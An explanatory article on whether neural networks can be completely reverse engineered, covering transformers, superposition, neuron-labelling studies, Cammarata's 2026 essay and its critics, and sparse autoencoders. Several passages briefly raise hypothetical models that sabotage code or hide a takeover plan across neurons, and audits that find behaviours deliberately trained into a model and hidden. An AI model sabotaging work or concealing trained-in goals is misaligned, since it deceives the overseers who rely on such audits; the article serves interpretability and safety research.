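# Can neural networks be completely reverse engineered into readable computational graphs?

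## What complete reverse engineering would require

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what the parts inside trained neural networks do. Its most ambitious goal is complete reverse engineering, which means describing every part of a network and how the parts interact, in enough detail to explain all the network's behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this goal as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal notation programmers use to write algorithms for people to read.

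Neural networks need to be reverse engineered because developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many intermediate lists. The input numbers can represent an image's pixels or a text's tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Layers of simple units called neurons compute the intermediate lists. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron using ReLU receives 2, 0 and 1, and its weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, the sum is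 4, and so is the output. If the last weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the output would be zero.

That output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. The network's parameters are its weights and a few other constants that training sets in the same way.

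Most language models use a design called the transformer. Nelson Elhage's *Transformers for software engineers* walks through one with the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector of 12,288 numbers called the residual stream. A lookup table supplies the starting values. Then 96 blocks each add to the vector in turn, and a final step converts the result into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

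Each block contains attention heads and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds in information from those positions in those proportions. The MLP layer contains the neurons and works on each position separately. If x is the residual vector, a neuron takes the dot product of x with its input vector r, applies the nonlinear function f, and adds f(r · x) times its output vector to the residual stream. Many newer models have gated neurons, which multiply f(r · x) by the dot product of x with a second input vector, so a neuron can give strongly negative outputs as well as strongly positive ones.

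*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an early layer's output can reach any later layer directly. Mapping the connections in a transformer therefore requires considering every pair of layers, not just neighbours. The channel is also crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 upstream neurons for every dimension available to carry their results.

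The difficulty is the number of steps, since no single step here is hard to follow. By Elhage's figures, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 9,216 attention heads and about 4.7 million neurons (49,152 in each layer). In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can record every weight and activation, and conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

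A computational graph is a diagram whose nodes are intermediate quantities and whose edges show which quantities are used to compute which others. Every neural network already has an exact and complete graph of this kind, but it is useless to a reader. Reverse engineering the network requires finding another graph that matches its computation and has meaningful nodes.

### The comparison with compiled software

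Researchers usually explain reverse engineering a neural network by comparing it with reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code with named variables and comments, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. A reverse engineer works back from the binary to something like the source. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or combination of neurons to a variable.

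Olah compares neural networks to ordinary programs to explain how a network might be understood without trying every input. For both, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody could try them all. Reverse engineers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, if someone can learn to read them.

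A researcher can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between two neurons without knowing what the activation at each end represents, just as a programmer can't interpret a line such as "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a program also has to decide where one variable ends and the next begins, since memory is only a long row of bits. Olah therefore considers the search for units that can be understood one at a time arguably the central task of the field.

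The comparison with compiled software fails in one important respect. In ordinary software, source code comes between the goal and the binary. Olah (2023) acknowledged in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training goes straight from the goal to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, saying that developers "grow" models rather than design them. There is therefore no original against which to check a reconstruction. There is also no guarantee that a readable version exists, as there is for a compiled program, which began as text that somebody understood.

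A smaller difference between programs and networks is how they use memory. Programs mostly keep one thing in each byte, partly because programmers find that convenient and partly because the hardware favours it. Networks have a weak tendency to do something similar, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. Many neurons still do not align with a single meaningful quantity, however. The residual stream lacks even this pressure, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

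In the 2023 talk, Olah estimated that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. Olah thought it might still be possible, and the 2022 essay cites as encouragement the fact that people often do come to understand very large binaries. This is less encouraging than it seems, because people wrote the source code for those binaries in parts small enough to maintain, and nothing in training requires a network to be organized that way.

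### Features, circuits and universality

Whether trained networks have readable parts anyway is an empirical matter, and much of the field traces its approach to one essay about it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
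- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally and uses, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one identifiable task.

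The best-supported features in the essay are the curve detectors, a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate them contain curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. They respond to artificial drawings of curves as expected. When an image rotates, one detector stops responding as the next starts. Their incoming weights implement a plausible method of detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use their output, and a replacement circuit with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. Even so, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates these neurons, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. These gaps are minor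 if the claim is only that the neurons detect curves, but not if the claim is to have explained everything.

Weights become readable in circuits. For example, the weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one at the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve. Window detectors excite a car detector in the upper part of its receptive field, and wheel detectors excite it in the lower part. The circuit for dog heads is more elaborate and spans four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way.

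Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors and one other family of simple features appeared in four image networks of different designs. If universality turned out to be false, they thought the work could continue but would change a great deal, since researchers might have to start over with each new model.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. It also reported that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are a serious obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

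"Curve Detectors" suggests that if every neuron were meaningful, and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, this would open a path to completely reverse engineering neural networks. The paper acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful. The conditional is still useful because it turns a vague ambition into a claim about neurons and connections that people can check.

Olah (2022) admits that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. Defining a feature as a property people can put into words excludes anything a network represents that people have no words for. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, because "car or cat" would then count as much as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that make up a network's representation, or as the things that would ideally each get their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Neither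 of these definitions gives researchers a way to tell when they have found all of a network's features.

### Three meanings of "fully"

People who disagree about whether anyone can fully understand a network often mean different things by the word.

Researchers who study individual neurons usually take complete reverse engineering to mean that every part of the network has a label. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights, have one main job. (A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative, counted separately because the two can mean different things.) The 90% is a count of labels, but Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, hopes for much more than labels. According to *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, Cammarata thinks that understanding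 a whole network may turn out easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ask for somewhat more than labels: short descriptions that also predict when a neuron will be active.

Researchers who trace circuits tend to call a graph complete when it reproduces the network's behaviour on a stated range of inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons is enough to control a language model's behaviour on one grammar benchmark. Such a result can be exact within its range, but it doesn't cover inputs outside it. A graph can also reproduce behaviour without any labels explaining what its parts do, just as the network's own weights reproduce its behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

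In the most demanding sense, complete reverse engineering lets a person answer any question about the network and know that no hidden structure overturns the answer. People who want interpretability to certify that a model is safe generally need this, and many sceptics doubt that anyone will achieve it. "Would this model ever sabotage the code it writes?" is a question about all inputs and all parts of the network at once, and correct labels for individual neurons can fail to answer it. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an example from Nanda's reply to Cammarata, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

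So a researcher who reports labels for 90% of a network's neurons and a critic who says nobody can yet rule out a hidden plan may both be right. Published definitions do not always help. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs comes close to the strictest standard, but a fairly modest result could satisfy the definition by accomplishing a practical goal.

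### From parts to a usable account

Complete reverse engineering works from the bottom up, starting with a network's smallest parts, its weights and neurons, and building towards its behaviour. Top-down study starts from behaviour or large-scale patterns, for instance by choosing a concept such as deception and searching the activations for a trace of it. Simon and colleagues also work top-down, but they look for laws that govern coarse statistics of training. They compare their subject to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

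Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, with a return to the earlier steps whenever validation fails. For a whole network, and for an account that a person is supposed to read, it helps to divide the work more finely:

1. Choose the units. They might be single neurons, combinations of neurons, or pieces of the weights.
2. Describe each unit, both what makes it active and what it does to later units.
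3. Join the units into a graph, including the attention heads that carry information between positions.
4. Test the graph for faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computes, as opposed to merely sounding right. The usual method is ablation: remove a part, or replace its output with an average, and see whether the behaviour changes as the graph predicts. The test also has to show how much the graph leaves out, and whether a different graph would have passed as well.
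5. Use the result, which for a large model may have millions of nodes.

At every stage, the units also have to stand for things that people can understand, and the methods have to keep working as models grow more capable.

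## Whether single neurons can serve as the units

Single neurons are the easiest units to use because they are already part of the network, so nobody has to train anything to find them. But they only help if most of them mean something on their own. Estimates of the share that do rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026, although the two figures measure different things.

### The cat-and-car neuron

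The best-known evidence against using single neurons as the units is a neuron in InceptionV1, unit 55 in layer 4e, that responded to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a neuron responds strongly.

A polysemantic neuron makes the weights around it hard to read too. If a neuron with three unrelated meanings feeds a later neuron that also has three, a positive weight between them could represent any of nine links between meanings, most of which may be accidental.

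For years most people in the field thought the mixture was arbitrary. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual account, in which a neuron just happened to respond to both cats and cars, though as far as anyone could tell they shared nothing it was responding to. Other image models had neurons that fired on poetry and on dice. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

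Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to explain why such neurons form. InceptionV1 has a clear car detector, but its output goes mainly to neurons in the next layer that looked like dog detectors. The researchers concluded that the network was saving space through superposition, storing the car feature among the dog neurons, which does little harm if cars and dogs rarely appear together.

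### Superposition in a toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the idea in a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input x is a list of features, most of them zero at any one time. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the same matrix transposed expands it again. The network has to reproduce its input:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

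Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions, which measures how much one feature leaks into the reading of another. Features with perpendicular directions do not leak into each other, but two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A network with five features to represent in two dimensions must therefore either drop three of them or have some leakage.

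Suppose it keeps all five features and spaces their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, each with length 1. The leakage between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions: 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the rest. If only the feature at 0° is active, its two neighbours each have a reading of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 brings these to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings.

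| Direction of feature | Reading, 0° active | Output | Reading, 0° and 144° active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network outputs a positive value for that feature and zero for the others. The value is 0.691 instead of 1, but making every direction about 1.2 times as long and changing the bias to −0.447 fixes that. When the features at 0° and 144° are active together, the network outputs zero for both and a positive value for the feature at 72°, which is inactive. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network in which activating "dog" and "heart" at once may register as "apple".

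Neighbouring features do not cause this problem. If those at 0° and 72° are both active, their outputs are exactly 1 and the other three are zero. The network therefore gets five of the ten possible pairs wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often pairs occur. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, 98% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. If each is active half the time, 81% of all inputs have two or more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that training produces superposition when features are rare. When features are common, the network represents only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions, and drops the rest.

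The two compressed numbers act as the neurons here. The first responds to the five features with 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, so it is polysemantic. Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. For example, if two neurons represent two features along directions at 45° to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Two neurons provide enough dimensions for two features, and a rotation separates them perfectly.

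If superposition is common in real networks, single neurons are the wrong units, and researchers first have to find the hidden directions. They use sparse autoencoders to try to do this. The toy model shows that superposition can arise in training and when to expect it, but researchers can't use it to determine whether the cat-and-car neuron is an example.

### Labels scored by simulation

A team at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes their three-step procedure. First, GPT-4 receives passages in which a neuron fires strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label such as "references to boats". Then GPT-4 receives only the label and some other passages, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.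 Finally, a program compares the estimates with the real activations.

Comparing the activations predicted from a label with the neuron's actual activations is a good idea, because it tests the label instead of relying on a person's feeling that it sounds right. Most of the labels failed this test, with only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) having labels that captured more than half of the variance in their activations (a correlation of about 0.7).

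A low score has several possible causes, which the test can't distinguish. The neuron may have no single meaning. GPT-4 may have missed the meaning when it wrote the label. Or the label may be right but GPT-4 may have been bad at turning it into numbers, since "references to boats" leaves unclear whether "harbour" should get a 2 or a 7. At the time, many people thought the main cause was that neurons had no single meaning.

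### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata worked on both the cat-and-car neuron and the labelling project. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay presented as a working hypothesis, and argued that the field had misinterpreted both.

On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push it in the negative direction. The Hindustan Times reports that pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. These cases are better evidence for the V shape than the original images, because a neuron that detected cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool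 table.

Leiphone also reports that the shape was easy to miss because InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs. Feature visualization generates images that maximize a neuron's activation, so it tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron mainly responds to something else. Cammarata changed the method so that the synthetic images produced activations closer to those from real photographs, and studied what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it.

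Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that, in the new version, Cammarata says the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects only V shapes, but it still contradicts the old view that the combination of cats and cars was arbitrary.

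Leiphone gives a similar account of the car-and-dog circuit, in which the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera directly and looks the same on both sides. They looked like dog neurons because the training images contained so many dogs. The car signal passes through them and then continues to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. The storage explanation requires a later neuron to recover the car signal from that particular combination, but Cammarata adds that none does, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the right shape. The car-and-dog circuit matters more than the cat-and-car neuron because it was the example that originally introduced superposition.

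Cammarata thinks most of what looks like arbitrary mixing comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic. Another neuron fired mainly on "pr" but also on web addresses full of apparently random characters, and the addresses turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words.

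Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, the features should rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Under recursive generalization, they should be related, and researchers should be able to see each one develop from an earlier one during training. Cammarata reports seeing this happen and says the pattern has held everywhere so far.

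Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to many unrelated features. Instead, all ten were readable, though broader than the original neurons. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others responded to circles.

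This is good evidence about that layer, but weaker evidence about language models. The toy model predicts superposition only for features that are rarely active. Curves and circles are in nearly every photograph, whereas a language model has to handle a huge number of rare things, such as surnames, drug names and place names. When features are common, the toy model also loses detail instead of using superposition to keep it, but it does this by dropping the less important features entirely rather than merging them.

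"Related" can also be interpreted loosely. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy manufactures or grows. The example is meant to show that a strange list can have a simple explanation, but it also shows how easily a clever reader or language model could find an explanation for a list that has none. The safeguard is to test whether the explanation predicts something new, as the V shape did with the pool table.

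### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

Besides the individual neurons, the essay and the reporting on it gave several overall figures.

| Figure | Network | What is counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short label predicts over half the variance in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
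| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, which leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles unexplained.

The 1.7% and 70% figures both describe GPT-2 XL, which did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole difference comes from better tools and a different criterion. With a sample of 500, chance adds only about four percentage points of uncertainty either way. A larger uncertainty comes from who judges whether a neuron has one main meaning, and how strictly.

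A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. By the 2026 criterion, the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has one main function with offshoots. It might fail the 2023 procedure if its label mentioned only the letters "iy", because that label would not predict its response to "do it yourself". A neuron can also get a high score from an automated judge and still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler subunits, describes a neuron in Google's small Gemma 3 270M model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, the highest of the three neurons shown.

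Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the figure a little. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. A neuron whose two poles each have a single main job, but different ones, counts as two successes in the table, though someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic. The distinction hardly affects GPT-2 XL, whose neurons have no second input vector and barely go below zero.

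The cutoff for counting weak activations matters more. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that fires strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text that may be about other voyages or steam engines. Counting the weak activations turns a single meaning into a vague theme. Cammarata says that in small samples of strong activations about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but that the exact figure depends on such choices, and that the essay kept a figure only because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

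Some of the apparent disorder in neurons also came from the tools. The Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat", and a tool that used only the preceding text recorded those cases as unrelated functions. Fixing an error like this raises the count of readable neurons without changing the network or the standard for readability. But nobody can say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% came from such fixes until someone applies the same test with both the old and new tools.

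### The companion paper and outside checks

According to the essay, a companion paper would cover larger models, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model with trillions of parameters. Tigges and colleagues published it on 10 November. Its findings are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication.

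Tigges and colleagues do provide measurements that the essay lacked. For each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The team then traced what makes each neuron fire and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

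They also tested written descriptions, using a method closer to the 2023 one. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it seems, because the two kinds of passage are usually about different subjects and because strong firing is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. Then for every passage it correctly picks out, it will wrongly pick out about 50 others.

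A harder test was whether a description can replace the neuron. The researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. Where neurons fire strongly, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. That is much better than the 2023 scores suggested, but it leaves out weak firing.

The closest thing to an outside check came two weeks later from Anthropic's fellows programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged by these inputs, it looks polysemantic, but in both cases it contributes the word "John" to the output. An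 automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, since a neuron could fire in several unrelated situations and still contribute only one concept each time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps researchers combine neurons into a larger account, because they don't have to reinterpret the output for each later layer.

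Other work from 2026 is mixed. Arora and colleagues had already found in January that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a layer's strongest neuron activations explain most of its computation and are about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder, a learned replacement for the layer. *DUNE* provides evidence against using single neurons as units. Besides the neuron for mathematics and everyday prose, it shows one that responds to web styling and conversation, and another that responds to chemistry, biology and software. These examples come from one layer of a very small model, so they don't establish how common such neurons are. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

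### The critics

The essay's most excited readers were mostly not specialists. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought it might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. Evžen Wybitul noticed that interpretability researchers on social media, including Leo Gao, mostly said the essay was fine.

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports two reasons: the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. The first objection seems right about the 90% figure, and Cammarata largely concedes it by saying that the number changes with the threshold. Cammarata answers that why things share a neuron matters much more than the number, which was never the main point.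 If they share it for a reason, a researcher can study that reason, whereas an arbitrary grouping contains nothing to learn.

Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Potts considers the essay hardly more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. The first criticism was fair in October, when the language-model figures came from preliminary audits, but it is less fair now that the companion paper has appeared. The second depends on which problems he means. Labelling neurons has become easier, but explaining how millions of them work together may not have.

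Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's "90%", because Hilton is talking about how a model works and Cammarata is counting neurons with an identifiable main job. Similarly, a person could know the job title of nearly everyone at a large company and still have almost no idea how it makes decisions.

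Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Cammarata and Nanda therefore disagree less than the headlines implied. Both think that many neurons have a recognisable theme, but they disagree about how much of the remaining work this makes easier.

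### What "one main job" leaves out

A neuron with one main job can still have effects that nobody knows about, for several reasons.

A neuron can have other jobs besides its main one, and these can be rare enough to be missing from a sample. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to "tornado". If a researcher examines 500 strong activations of a neuron and finds no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.6%. That is negligible for most purposes, but not if the worry is a model that behaves badly only in unusual situations, because a label that works on ordinary text may not work there. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), makes this point against both Goodfire publications, arguing that the choice of test prompts matters because one of the original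 reasons for interpretability was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

Weak activations are another gap. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over a body of text, so it can hide large effects on a few passages. A small total effect also doesn't prove that each piece of the missing 92.2% is unimportant. A hundred neurons that each push the residual stream by 0.01 in the same direction have the same effect as one neuron that pushes it by 1, and labels for strong activations wouldn't cover any of them.

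A full description of a neuron must also cover both what makes it fire and what it then writes. The "John" neuron makes no sense without the second part. A neuron always adds the same output vector, varying only in scale and sign, so later layers receive the same signal from this one whether a password cracker or a Gospel activated it. If the model has to treat the two differently, it must use other information, usually from other neurons that are active at the same time. So even when a neuron's function is clear, its effects may depend on which other neurons are active.

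Nanda argues that a full understanding has to go beyond individual neurons and explain how they connect to form circuits. In arithmetic, for example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which small sets of neurons do sums using rough rules, such as detecting that a number falls within a certain range. A person can label each of those neurons correctly, but none of the labels contains the answer to the sum. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

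Cammarata has moved some way towards this view. The essay describes neurons less as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. Cammarata calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and suggests asking what a neuron lets through and keeps out. This question is better for reverse engineering but harder to answer, and the 90% figure doesn't address it. Reading the passages where a neuron fires can show that it is about the Titanic, but finding out what it lets through requires following its output into the rest of the network.

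Individual neurons can be useful before a network has been completely reverse engineered. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model by adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

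Even if every neuron were interpretable, some of a network's concepts might not correspond to any single neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many transcoder features are just copies of single neurons, but that transcoders also represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron matches.

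## Replacing neurons with learned units

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using a long list of learned units instead of the layer's own neurons. The method is based on the assumption that superposition is common, so that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions. Training is meant to find those directions without a predefined list of concepts.

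### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The autoencoder then processes each recorded vector h in two steps:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder first produces one number for each item, called a latent, in a dictionary that may have thousands or millions of latents. Nearly all of these numbers should be zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values in z. If the result, ĥ, is close to h, the short list of active latents describes what the layer was representing.

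In the toy network with five features spaced around a circle, for example, the layer's two numbers are 1.309 and 0.951 when the features at 0° and 72° are both active. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions takes the dot product of this vector with each of them, which gives 1.309 for the two active features and a negative number for the other three. Adding a bias of −0.309 and applying the ReLU turns these into 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The decoder then adds the first two directions, which gives 1.309 and 0.951 again. This example skips the difficult part, which is learning the directions.

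In the original design, training minimizes this loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent. The penalty is needed because the autoencoder could otherwise rebuild each vector from a mixture of hundreds of meaningless latents. Minimizing the penalty alone would switch every latent off, so the error term is needed too.

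The penalty also makes the autoencoder record features as weaker than they are. Suppose one feature is active with strength s, and its latent has activation z and a direction of length 1. The loss is then (s − z)² + αz, which is lowest when z = s − α/2. If α is 0.2, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. A popular newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. This avoids the shrinkage, but the autoencoder has to use the same number of latents for a comma as for a difficult line of code.

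Early results were encouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* extracted readable latents from the same one-layer model whose neurons had mostly scored zero. Within a year, researchers had trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), many people hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let them check a claim such as "this model will never lie". Such a list would also supply the nodes of the graph needed for reverse engineering.

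### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs a real model's activations perfectly. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4 using an autoencoder with 16 million latents. With just one layer's activations replaced, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training compute.

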